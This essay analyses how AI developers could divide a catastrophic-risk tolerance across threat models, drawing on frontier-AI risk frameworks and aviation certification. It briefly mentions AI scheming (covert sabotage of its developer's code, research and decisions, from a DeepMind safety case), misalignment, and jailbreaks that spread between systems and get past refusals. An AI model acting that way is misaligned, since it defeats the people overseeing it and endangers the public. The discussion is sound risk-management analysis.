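# Dividing an AI developer's tolerance for catastrophic risk across threat models

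## What it means to divide a risk tolerance

Companies that build advanced AI systems, and governments that regulate them, can set a risk tolerance, which is the highest total probability of catastrophe they will accept from a system over a stated period. A catastrophe might be thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Dividing the tolerance means giving each danger its own limit, so that the limits together stay within the total. Engineers who certify airliners, protect trains and build flood defences faced versions of this problem before AI developers did, and solved it in different ways.

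Suppose a developer accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe per year and sees three ways its system could cause one. Someone could use it to make a biological weapon, someone could use it to attack critical computer systems, or the system could pursue aims its developers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. Neither the bioweapons team nor the alignment team can work out from the 1% limit alone how low its own risk must be. If the bioweapons team has reduced its risk to 0.4% a year and the other two teams hold theirs at 0.2% each, the total is about 0.8%, which is within the limit. If the other two are at 0.5% each, the total is about 1.4%, which exceeds the limit even though the bioweapons team has done the same work.

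### The terms

Each of those three dangers is a threat model, meaning a described route by which an AI system could lead to catastrophe. The phrase comes from computer security, where it refers to dangers that threaten a system, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes. AI developers use it for dangers the system poses to everyone else. A share is the part of the risk tolerance that a developer assigns to one threat model. Risk budget is another name for the risk tolerance when it is treated as a quantity to divide and use up, as *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposed for AI developers.

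Baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe through one threat model before the safety measures under consideration are applied, and residual risk is the probability that remains afterward. Risk managers in other industries usually call the starting level "inherent risk". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use "baseline risk" differently, for the danger that would exist without the AI system, such as the cyberattacks that criminals already carry out. For such dangers, they would usually limit the absolute increase that the AI causes rather than the percentage increase, because a 5% rise in heart-attack deaths kills far more people than a 5% rise in shark deaths. The 1% in the example is likewise the chance that the developer's system causes a catastrophe, excluding catastrophes that would have happened anyway.

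The period a risk tolerance covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months may suit AI companies because it matches the business year, but they add that a one-year limit would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and other safety-critical industries followed. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of safety cases for AI that ends in a judgement of overall risk. The developer first describes the system and where it will run, then breaks the broad claim of "no catastrophe" into narrower ones, for instance that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained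 model) will never leave the company's servers. The developer defends these claims first for small groups of AI systems acting alone and then for many acting together. At the end, the developer should be able to show that the probability of catastrophe during the deployment period is below an acceptable level; the paper's example is 0.1%. The developer can also put a probability on every claim and combine these into an overall probability, but the paper makes this optional.

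The scheme places threat models under a total risk tolerance of 0.1% but has no rule for dividing that total among them.

### Four rules

Write B for the risk tolerance, n for the number of threat models and s for the share of any one of them.

The equal-shares rule gives every threat model the same share, s = B/n. The developer above would allow each of its three threat models a third of 1%. The rule uses no information about the threat models except their number, and its weakness is that the limits depend on how the developer counts them. If the developer splits cyberattack into attacks on power grids and attacks on banks, n rises to four, the bioweapons team's limit drops from 0.33% to 0.25%, and cyberattack as a whole gets half the budget, even though the risks themselves haven't changed.

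Proportional shares gives each threat model a share of the tolerance in proportion to its baseline risk: s = B × p/P, where B is the total tolerance, p is the threat model's baseline risk, and P is the sum of all the baselines. Every team then has to cut its risk by the same factor, P/B. If the baselines sum to 10% and the tolerance is 1%, each team has to cut its risk tenfold.

Equal marginal cost sets the shares so that the last unit of risk removed costs the same for every threat model. If C(s) is the cost of holding a threat model's risk down to its share s, C must have the same slope at s for every threat model. Otherwise the company could save money without changing its total risk. Suppose the last hundredth of a percentage point costs $1 million to remove from cyberattack and $5 million to remove from misalignment. The company could save $5 million by letting misalignment risk rise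 by that hundredth, then spend a little over $1 million to cut cyberattack risk by another hundredth, for a net saving of nearly $4 million.

A reserve is the part of the risk tolerance set aside for dangers outside the identified threat models. If the developer holds back a fraction r, it has (1 − r) × B left, which it can divide by any of the other three rules. For example, a company could reserve a fifth of a 1% tolerance and divide the remaining 0.8% equally, by baseline risk or by marginal cost. AI developers have some reason to keep a reserve. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve developers, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks.

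All of this assumes that the shares add up to the total, which is close enough for risks this small. Under Clymer and colleagues' formula, three independent risks of a third of 1% each combine to about 0.997%.

A developer can also divide its total tolerance in other ways than by threat model. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for continuous estimation of AI risk, sums separate budgets for datasets, hardware and models into a total. That may suit an engineering organisation, but a single bioweapons catastrophe could involve all three, and it would be hard to say which budget it had used up.

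### Risk and resources

A threat model's share of the risk tolerance sets how much residual risk may remain from that threat model. People often confuse this with how much money and staff the threat model should receive. The two are related through the threat model's baseline risk and its difficulty, meaning the resources needed to cut that risk by a fixed factor.

Equal shares of risk can require very different spending, as some invented figures show. If biological misuse and misalignment each have a baseline risk of 3% and a share of 0.3%, each needs a tenfold cut. That cut might cost $5 million for biological misuse and $50 million for misalignment. Tightening the misalignment share to 0.03% would require a second tenfold cut. If that cost as much as the first, misalignment would have the smaller share but need $100 million in total. A threat model whose baseline is already below its share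 needs no new money, and the unused part of its share is wasted unless the company moves it to another team.

Setting the shares by equal marginal cost takes costs into account, but it still does not equalise spending. If each tenfold cut in risk costs a fixed sum, as in the example, a threat model that is ten times as difficult gets a share ten times as large.

Koessler and colleagues argue that one advantage of numerical limits is that they let a company allocate safety resources consistently. The company can state cyber risk and biological risk in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and hold both to the same level. This effectively gives each threat an equal share of the risk tolerance, though the company could spend very different amounts to bring each one down to that level. They also concede that a company could allocate resources consistently using risk estimates alone, without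 setting limits.

A share is an upper limit, and a team whose risk is within its share may still have to reduce that risk further. Many industries add the ALARP principle, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and ALARP applies in between. A developer that adopted ALARP would set shares as upper limits and then ask each team what else it could reasonably do to reduce risk.

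### Why divide at all

A developer could instead leave its tolerance undivided, add up its risks before each release and compare the sum with the limit. American launch regulators moved toward this approach in 2016. To simplify licensing, they replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast) with one limit of 1 in 10,000 on all three combined. The total allowed risk rose only slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million, but an operator under the combined limit can let the blast risk exceed 30 in a million when the other two are low.

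That works when one organisation can estimate every danger by similar methods and do the sum in one place. AI developers are far from being able to do this. The people who stop a model from helping with pathogens need biologists and filters on what users can ask. The people who study misalignment run different experiments and need different evidence, and each group needs to know its target before the other finishes. Campos and colleagues want most of this work done before the final training run begins, partly because strong security takes a long time to build and partly because pressure to compromise grows as the release date nears. A pooled sum computed just before release would come too late to guide that work.

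Reviewers also tend to take one argument at a time. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examined a single safety case about one family of dangers. In it, Google DeepMind argued that its model was not capable of scheming, meaning covertly working against its developers. The argument covered three threat models, which were sabotage of code, of research and of decisions. The reviewers found no argument that this list was complete and no sign of a recognised method of hazard analysis, and they concluded that the overall residual risk of the deployment was unknown. Ziosi and colleagues find the same gap across the industry. Developers' safety policies accept or reject risks individually, and the step that would combine them is often absent or only implicit. So developers have already divided the problem, but most lack a total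 that the parts should add up to.

Someone must also be able to block a release that would exceed a threat model's share of the tolerance. Campos and colleagues recommend a named owner for each risk, clear go/no-go rules for senior managers, and a halt to development whenever safeguards fall short of the level the risk tolerance requires. If each risk has its own share, its owner can point to a definite limit when objecting to a release. Otherwise, others can always reply that another team has risk to spare. Current practice falls short of these recommendations. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from most of the twelve policies who held the final decision or a veto, and every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance.

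Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. If each threat model has a fixed share of the tolerance, exceeding any one share makes the whole model unacceptable. Some established practices are looser and allow an excess in one place if the operator has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere.

Dividing a risk tolerance across threat models has a drawback, because the threats interact. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its rules) that spreads from one AI system to the next, so that systems that each passed their own test fail together. Stolen weights would raise the risk from both bioweapons and cyberattacks. Better security would lower both risks, but a table that gives each threat model its own share of the tolerance has no obvious place for a measure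 that affects several.

### For and against a numerical limit

All four rules require a number to divide, and most AI developers do not have one. They rely on capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. Some do publish figures. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, records one policy under which a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These are limits on test scores, so adding them together would not give a probability of catastrophe.

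Koessler and colleagues make the case for limits on risk itself. Such limits address harm to society directly, while a capability is a proxy that may turn out to be harmless. Limits on risk also tie estimates to decisions, so a company cannot commission a risk estimate and then ignore it. If the company sets its limit before seeing the estimate, it will find it harder to argue that any level of risk is acceptable. A regulator who sets a limit on risk can let the company choose its safeguards, which avoids writing today's methods into law, but the regulator then needs enough expertise to check the company's estimates.

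Against this stands the difficulty of estimating the risk at all, which Koessler and colleagues treat as the main objection. Past incidents are few, researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail, and the relevant facts are scattered: companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. A limit also tempts companies to produce low estimates. One remedy is to give separate assessors separate steps of a biological attack, from the idea through to the release, so that no single person controls the answer. (Proportional shares would add the opposite temptation, since a team with a higher baseline estimate gets a larger share.)

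A further objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and its makers cannot foresee or answer for every use. But courts already decide which consequences a person must answer for, and a regulator could likewise state which harms count. Another is that choosing the number requires putting a value on lives and future generations, and people disagree about those values. But companies already make that choice implicitly each time they release a model.

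In 2024 Koessler and colleagues concluded that risk limits should inform decisions without determining them. They recommended that developers use the limits to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds. A company whose system crosses a risk limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run deeper tests, but would not face an automatic ban.

Estimation has improved since. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for turning a described route to harm into a numerical estimate that a developer or regulator can compare with a limit, and demonstrates them on AI-assisted cyberattacks. The risk of losing control over an AI system is harder to estimate because, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, there is no relevant historical record. A developer that divided its 1% tolerance today could therefore check with some confidence whether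 its cyber team was within its share, but would be close to guessing for its alignment team.

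## The proposal to give AI developers a risk budget

In February 2025, Campos and colleagues described how a developer could turn its risk budget into limits that engineers can test. The developer uses up the budget as it builds more capable models. Most of the group were at SaferAI, a nonprofit that also grades AI companies' safety policies.

They want the tolerance to combine a probability, a severity and a period, such as a maximum yearly chance of causing a given amount of economic damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a probability attached to a described scenario, such as a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That limit is loose, because an event with a 10% yearly chance is more likely than not to happen within seven years. They think a regulator should choose the figure through a democratic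 process. No regulator did this for AI when they wrote, so they asked developers to set and document a figure themselves, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

### From a budget to thresholds

Developers cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe directly, so the method uses two kinds of proxy. A key risk indicator signals danger. The main one is the model's score on tests of a dangerous ability, and a limit on that score is the capability threshold that many developers already use. Other risk indicators come from outside the company, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for instance by how often users get past the model's refusals. The developer pairs each limit on a risk indicator with a limit on a control indicator. If a model reaches the capability threshold,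 the safeguards must reach the strength paired with it, or development stops until they do.

To find the right pairs, the developer needs a risk model, which breaks a route to harm into steps and estimates a probability for each. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts in structured rounds. The experts might say which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company in the S&P 500 rose by ten percentage points. Those tasks then become the test, so a score on it gives information about risk that an ordinary benchmark score does not.

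Their worked example is fictional. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for language models, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in economic damage under 1%. (They write "below $500M", evidently meaning above.) The security levels rate how hard the model is to steal. They concede in a footnote that such numerical links are hard to establish with current methods.

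Fixing any two of the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the required strength of safeguards determines the third. Let R(k, c) be the risk that remains when the model has capability k and safeguards of strength c. R rises with k and falls with c, and the developer must keep it at or below its tolerance, s. If the developer fixes s and k, it can work out the weakest safeguards that bring R down to s. If it fixes s and c, it can work out how capable the model may be. If it fixes k and c without choosing s, it has still accepted some level of risk, and outsiders can rarely tell what that level is. Campos and colleagues say that every AI developer was in this position at the time.

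To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model that scores 60% would carry a 5% yearly risk from cyber misuse without safeguards. If the budget allows a 1% yearly risk from cyber misuse, the safeguards must remove 80% of the risk. If it allows only 0.5%, they must remove 90%. If the best available safeguards remove only 80%, the developer can meet the 0.5% limit only by holding the model to a capability at which the risk without safeguards is 2.5%.

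Campos and colleagues think this last situation is the usual one. Few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so capability is the main thing a developer can adjust. A threat model's share of the risk budget therefore limits how capable an AI model may become in the related field, and a company that gives cyber misuse a small share may have to sell a weaker coding model.

The Cybench example is simpler than a real case because it pairs the capability with only one control. Level 3 security makes it harder for a thief to copy the model, but it doesn't stop a paying customer from using the model to attack someone. The framework addresses such misuse with a second class of controls, on how people use the deployed model. A third class, assurance processes, would give positive evidence that a model able to cause harm will not do so. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no such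 process that gave strong guarantees for large language models, so a developer that gave misalignment a small share of its risk budget could not rely on stronger assurance to stay within it and would have to limit the model's capability.

### Shares by expected benefit

Campos and colleagues give brief guidance on dividing the budget. Developers allocate it among the capabilities they are developing, each of which brings its own scenarios of harm. Experts should advise on the allocation, taking into account each capability's expected benefits, the company's strategic priorities and the model's intended focus. A developer that specializes in coding might give more of the budget to cyber misuse, since coding skill also helps attackers.

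This is a fifth rule, alongside equal shares, proportional shares, equal marginal cost and the reserve, and can be called shares by expected benefit. Campos and colleagues give no formula, but the simplest would be s = B × v/V, where s is a threat model's share, B is the risk tolerance, v is the expected benefit of the capability behind that threat model, and V is the sum of those benefits across threat models. If a company expected 60% of its model's benefit to come from coding, the capability behind cyber misuse, then cyber misuse would get 0.6 percentage points of a 1% tolerance.

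The simple formula can give a large share of the risk budget to a threat model that needs little of it, because it is based on the total benefit of a capability and ignores how much of that benefit depends on the extra risk. Under a more careful version, the developer would estimate the benefit of the last unit of risk in each field and move risk between fields until those benefits were equal. If the developer counts giving up a capability as a cost of cutting risk, this version becomes the same as the equal-marginal-cost rule.

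People accept risks in return for benefits, which is the basic argument for weighing benefits when dividing the tolerance. A coding company loses little if its model refuses questions about viruses, so it can give biological threats a small share of its risk tolerance and use the rest on capabilities its customers value. Developers already weigh benefits to some extent. Ziosi and colleagues note that Meta pairs its risk assessments with benefit assessments and that Anthropic refers to both when it defines deployment standards.

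The main objection is that the rule loosens the limit where the developer earns most. A strict limit would do the most good there, because commercial pressure to release is also strongest. The gains go to the company and its customers, but the harm may fall on others, such as a hospital whose records an attacker locks. The estimate of benefit would probably come from the company's own sales forecasts. If coding revenue doubled in a year, the cyber share of the risk budget would grow even though cyberattacks had become no less harmful. "Strategic priorities" are an even weaker basis, since the company can change them whenever it likes.

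The rule fixes the total, so any increase in the share for cyber misuse requires an equal cut elsewhere. This defends the rule only when the company can estimate the risks involved about equally well. Suppose it raises the cyber share to 0.6% and offsets this by cutting the share for misalignment, a risk it can barely estimate, to 0.2%. The extra cyber risk is then real, but the actual risk from misalignment may not fall.

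Dividing the budget by capability is also difficult because one capability can contribute to more than one threat model. Coding skill would help a criminal attack a bank, and it would help a misaligned model sabotage its developer's software. The portion of the budget given to coding therefore does not correspond to a single threat model's share.

Ziosi and colleagues doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits such decisions, because it copes badly with high uncertainty, effects on the wider public and harms that are hard to measure. One alternative they list is robust decision making. Planners use it for climate and disaster risk, testing each option against many plausible futures instead of relying on one forecast. A developer could test a proposed division of its risk budget in the same way, by checking whether it would still keep total risk low if misalignment were ten times more likely than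 the best guess.

The benefits of a capability may be a better basis for deciding how much to spend on safeguards than for deciding how much risk to accept. A company that earns most of its income from coding can afford to spend the most on defences against cyber misuse. When a capability is valuable, it could pay for stronger safeguards and leave that threat's share of the risk budget unchanged.

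### Offsetting one risk with another

A company that sets its shares of the risk budget before training will sometimes find that one team has exceeded its share while another has used less than its own. Offsetting the excess with an equal or greater reduction elsewhere is called "globally at least equivalent" in IEC 31010, a standard catalogue of risk-assessment techniques that Ziosi and colleagues cite. If the risk from cyber misuse were 0.5% against a share of 0.4%, the developer could still release the model as long as it had brought the risk from biological misuse at least 0.1 percentage points below its share.

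Requiring offsets is stricter in one respect than dividing the risk budget by expected benefit. Under the benefit rule, a developer can loosen its cyber limit because it expects coding to be valuable, whereas under an offset rule it must first reduce risk elsewhere and show that it has done so.

It is hard to define "equivalent" here. Ziosi and colleagues note that the harms from advanced AI include financial loss, physical injury, erosion of public trust and violations of rights, which may have no common unit, and that combining them into one figure loses information. Measuring two threats in probability doesn't necessarily make them comparable either, because a 0.1% chance of a $500 million loss is not equivalent to a 0.1% chance of a pandemic. Developers' published policies judge each risk separately and leave these questions open. A company can only apply an offset if it also has criteria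 for its total risk.

European transport regulators use a principle with a similar name, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), under which a new system may not be riskier than the existing state of the art. It compares a new system with an old one, whereas "globally at least equivalent" weighs one risk against another. AI developers often make the first kind of comparison, but against shifting baselines such as their own previous model or a competitor's latest. Ziosi and colleagues warn that absolute risk can then rise across the industry without anyone noticing. Stelling and colleagues found such a clause in Anthropic's policy of May 2025. If another company developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the ground that it would add little to the total risk. OpenAI had a comparable clause. A fixed budget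 does not grow when a competitor is careless, although a company could still argue that its own contribution to the risk had shrunk.

### How developers scored on stating a tolerance

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues reported how close twelve developers had come to stating a numerical tolerance for catastrophic risk, which all these rules divide. They graded each published safety policy on 65 criteria from the framework of Campos and colleagues, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Three people worked on both papers, so the scores measure how close each policy comes to the graders' own ideal, which they describe as aspirational.

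Meta scored 22% for stating a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Most companies had described what they wanted to avoid, and Meta did this best, with a list of catastrophic outcomes for each field, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale scams. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and set none for loss of control over the AI system.

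No company said what probability of such an outcome it would accept. Their statements therefore cover the severity part of a risk tolerance but not the probability, which is the part a developer would divide across threat models. Google DeepMind also declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, because it regarded its capability levels for that risk as exploratory. Misalignment would therefore have no share of a divided budget.

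Developers also scored poorly on the later steps of the method. None scored above 10% on setting numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempted jailbreaks succeed. None scored above 50% on showing that its pairs of thresholds keep the remaining risk within a tolerance. No company documented how it chose the level of risk it would accept, and nearly all scored zero on seeking outside guidance on that level.

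The graders looked only at published policies, so a company could have scored badly despite careful private estimates, or well because of good intentions on paper. Some of the scores also depend on judgment, though the absence of probabilities from the policies can be checked directly. The assessment predates Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, which rate four threat models side by side.

### Safety margins and reserves

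The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission was to begin enforcing them a year later. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it.

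The Code's text, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a company that signs to define measurable tiers for each serious risk it identifies. The tiers must be based mainly on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company must then justify why each risk is acceptable and why the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, a judgment that most published policies lacked. The Code leaves the method to the company, which can meet the requirement with a reasoned argument instead of adding up its risks. It may express an estimate as a probability or as a word such as "moderate" or "critical", and estimates given as words cannot be added up and compared with a limit.

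Signatories must also include a safety margin when they judge each risk. The margin has to allow for changes in the danger, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment. It also has to allow for errors in the assessment, perhaps because the testers failed to draw out everything the model could do, and for safeguards that fail because someone gets around them or switches them off. Each company has to report its margins to the EU's AI Office and say what would invalidate its justification. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often left such margins out when they applied their own thresholds.

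A margin can look like a reserve because both hold back part of the allowed risk. For example, a developer might divide a 1% tolerance into three equal shares of about 0.33%. If each team must keep its estimate a fifth below its share, each aims for about 0.27%, and the three total 0.8%. If the developer instead reserves a fifth of the tolerance and divides the rest equally, each team gets the same 0.27%. In both cases, 0.2 percentage points remain unused on paper.

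The margin covers errors in the risk estimates for dangers the company has identified, while the reserve covers dangers that no team is responsible for. If the cyber team estimates its risk at 0.27% and the true figure is 0.33%, the margin keeps the team within its share. If a new threat model appears with a risk of 0.2%, a company with a reserve can give it that amount at once. A company with only margins would have to use the allowance for its existing teams' errors, and if those errors then occurred, the total would exceed 1%. A developer that wants protection against both problems needs both a margin and a reserve.

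Giving each threat model its own margin can also reserve more of the risk budget than necessary. Suppose each team's margin of 0.067 points is just large enough to cover its likely error. If the three errors are independent, some will cancel, so the likely error of the sum is about 0.12 points. One pooled margin could then be smaller than the three separate margins, which total 0.2 points. But all three teams may use the same techniques to draw out a model's abilities, and a flaw in those techniques would make every estimate too low. The errors would then add up, and a pooled margin would have to be as large as the three separate margins combined.

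The Code asks signatories to look for surprises through open-ended testing of the model. Campos and colleagues ask for the same, and expect developers to revise their risk models and thresholds if testing during training turns up something new. Neither asks developers to reserve part of their risk tolerance for such a discovery. A developer that found a new threat late in training would have to reduce the other threats' shares after teams had designed safeguards around the larger shares.

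### Dividing by component

*CENTRY*, a proposal published in November 2026, instead divides the budget among datasets, hardware and models. It describes software that monitors a deployed AI system, infers how risky the system is from its inputs and actions, and intervenes when the risk is too high. One practical advantage of this division is that an operator can change each of the three components. The monitor could cut off a dataset, reduce the available computing power, switch to a safer model or require human approval for certain actions. An operator has no single adjustment of this kind for biological misuse.

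The paper presents the split as a convenient first approximation. It does not claim that the three sources of risk are independent or that the system's behaviour is enough to tell them apart. When components interact, the guarantee for the total is weaker, because the total may exceed the sum of the three budgets by an amount the operator has to estimate. Interacting threat models create the same problem.

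*CENTRY* also defines risk as expected harm, the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Many small harms can therefore use up as much of the budget as one rare catastrophe, so the scheme is poorly suited to a tolerance concerned only with catastrophes. The monitor must act if any one component exceeds its budget, even when the total is within bounds.

The paper gives no rule for setting the three budgets, but it does give one for dividing δ, the probability the operator will accept that any component exceeds its budget at any of the next T steps. With three components and T steps, there are 3T possible violations, and the probability that at least one occurs is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. The operator can therefore keep the overall probability within δ by limiting each violation's probability to a share of δ, as long as the shares sum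 to no more than δ. The simplest division gives each an equal share, δ/(3T).

With δ at 1% and a horizon of 100 steps, each component's chance of exceeding its budget at each step can be only about 1 in 30,000. The guarantee also fails unless the monitor's probability estimates are accurate to within that figure, which shrinks as the horizon lengthens. A service that handles millions of requests a day would soon need estimates far more accurate than anyone could check. An unequal split would help if the operator knew that one component, such as hardware, rarely caused trouble, because it could then give most of δ to the other two. The paper therefore recommends the equal split only where there is "no principled reason to favor one component", and adds that this split "need not be efficient".

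## Airliner certification: the same limit for every failure condition

Aviation regulators have used an equal split since the 1970s. They require any failure condition that could destroy an airliner to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, whichever system it arises in. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more faults, such as the loss of all cockpit displays, and corresponds roughly to an AI developer's threat model.

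### Where one in a billion comes from

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on how to show that an aircraft's systems are safe, traces the figure to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of those accidents came from the aircraft's own systems. They reasoned that a new design should do better than that, so its systems should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million flight hours.

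For Concorde, the regulators limited only this total. During certification they realised that analysing every hazard to check the sum was laborious and rather impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the risk tolerance. With a tolerance B of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour and a count n of 100, each share is s = B/n = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

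The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, repeats the arithmetic in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* and is more open about the last step. Nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the total until engineers have put numbers on all its systems and analysed them together, so regulators "assumed, arbitrarily," that there were about a hundred catastrophic conditions. They gave each condition an equal share because they could not add up the actual risks. American launch regulators could add up theirs, and in 2016 they pooled their separate limits.

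Regulators sort failure conditions into classes by severity, and the permitted probability falls by a factor of a hundred with each step up.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
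| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The shares are therefore equal within a class but not between classes. The limits are also approximate. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit, because component failure rates are rarely known precisely.

### What the rule does for designers

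A manufacturer knows these limits before it designs anything. Early in a project, its engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed or misbehaved, and assign each failure condition to a class. The class determines the limit that the design must meet. Suppose the failure of a certain computer would be catastrophic, and such computers fail about once in 100,000 hours. One computer is far too unreliable. If the designers add a second that fails independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is about one in ten billion, which is within the limit.

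The landing-gear team can do this without asking the flight-control team how much risk it plans to use. Suppliers cannot bargain over the limit, since it is the same for everybody. The regulator does not have to know which system is the most dangerous or what it would cost to make each one safer, so the rule is a cautious choice when nobody knows the costs.

The drawback is that no other team can use the unused part of a share, even a team that is spending heavily to get from two in a billion down to one. But the unused shares also make the aircraft safer than the arithmetic requires, which probably explains part of why the rule has worked even though it is based on such a rough count.

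Some dangers get no numerical share. The FAA exempts emergency exits and emergency lighting, because evacuations vary so much that nobody can calculate the probability of a failure that matters. It requires particular design features or reliability tests for them instead. Software errors are a larger exception. *System Design and Analysis*, the earlier European guidance from the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), called it infeasible to assess how many errors remain in a program after testing. Manufacturers instead follow a prescribed development process, which is stricter for software whose failure would do more harm. In *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ellims (2024) reported that, as a result, engineers enter software in their calculations with a failure rate of zero.

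This weakens the analogy with AI, because software is the part of an airliner that most resembles an AI model. An AI developer that assigns one share of its risk tolerance to misalignment and another to cyberattack is relying on numerical probabilities, which aviation regulators chose not to use for ordinary code.

### The count of 100

Because the limit for each catastrophic condition is fixed at one in a billion per hour, the total risk depends on how many such conditions an aircraft has. With 100 conditions at the limit, the total is one in ten million per hour. With 300, it is three in ten million, or nine in ten million if every calculation also used the FAA's factor of three. That last figure is close to the rate of severe accidents from all causes that the British regulators started from.

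If a manufacturer splits one failure condition into two, the limits for the other conditions stay the same and the total rises. An AI developer that split a threat model would have to shrink the other shares, because its total is fixed. A manufacturer could try to pass a condition with a probability of three in a billion by listing it as three conditions, one for each cause. The FAA guards against this by requiring that the probability of a condition include every combination of failures that contributes to it.

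The FAA has not changed the limit as aircraft have become more complicated. It keeps the Concorde values because it considers the safety achieved in service still acceptable, and it warns that they "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". Manufacturers must also support their calculations with engineering judgment, and a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The service record is therefore evidence for the numbers, design rules and judgment combined, and cannot show that 100 was the right count of failure conditions.

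How often catastrophes occur also depends on the size of the fleet. *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (Ladkin, 2024), from the same discussion, quotes a 1982 book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye on what the limit was meant to achieve. Lloyd and Tye imagined 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, or 300,000 hours in total. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, one catastrophe would occur about every 33 years, which they considered close to "virtually never". Ladkin pointed out that fleets have since grown, and counted 1,115 Boeing 787s in service. At 3,000 hours a year each, the same assumptions give one catastrophe about every three years.

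Ellims was replying to Phil Koopman, an engineer who works mainly on car safety. Koopman thought the number could easily be 10 to 100 times too permissive if the aim is that no aircraft of a type ever suffers such a failure, citing larger fleets, longer flying lives and more equipment that can fail catastrophically. He also recalled the assumed count as perhaps ten and was unsure whether anyone had written it down. For the 787, restoring the 33-year interval would require a limit about eleven times stricter.

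A defender of the limit can reply that passengers care about the risk per hour, which does not rise when an airline buys more aircraft. An AI developer whose risk tolerance is a yearly total cannot make this reply. If it sets limits per conversation or task, it must tighten them as use grows, or its yearly risk will grow at the same pace.

The number of catastrophic conditions also depends on the level at which an engineer counts them. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in a helicopter magazine, puts the number at only a few for the whole aircraft, such as unrecoverable loss of control, each with many possible causes in separate systems. Counting at that level is safer, because ten conditions at one in a billion give a total of one in a hundred million, a tenth of the British target. Regulators have since carried the limit over to quite different machines.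 The International Federation of Airworthiness, which derives the limit in the same way for a large aircraft, notes that EASA plans to apply it to small electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over crowded areas. In that case the limit is a standard of its own, and nobody is dividing a budget among 100 conditions.

### No single failure may be catastrophic

Under a second rule, designers must assume that any single component will fail during any flight, however unlikely the failure, and the result must not be catastrophic. This rule does not depend on the number of failure conditions or on any probability estimate. A part whose failure would destroy the aircraft is unacceptable even if the manufacturer calculates that it fails once in a hundred billion hours.

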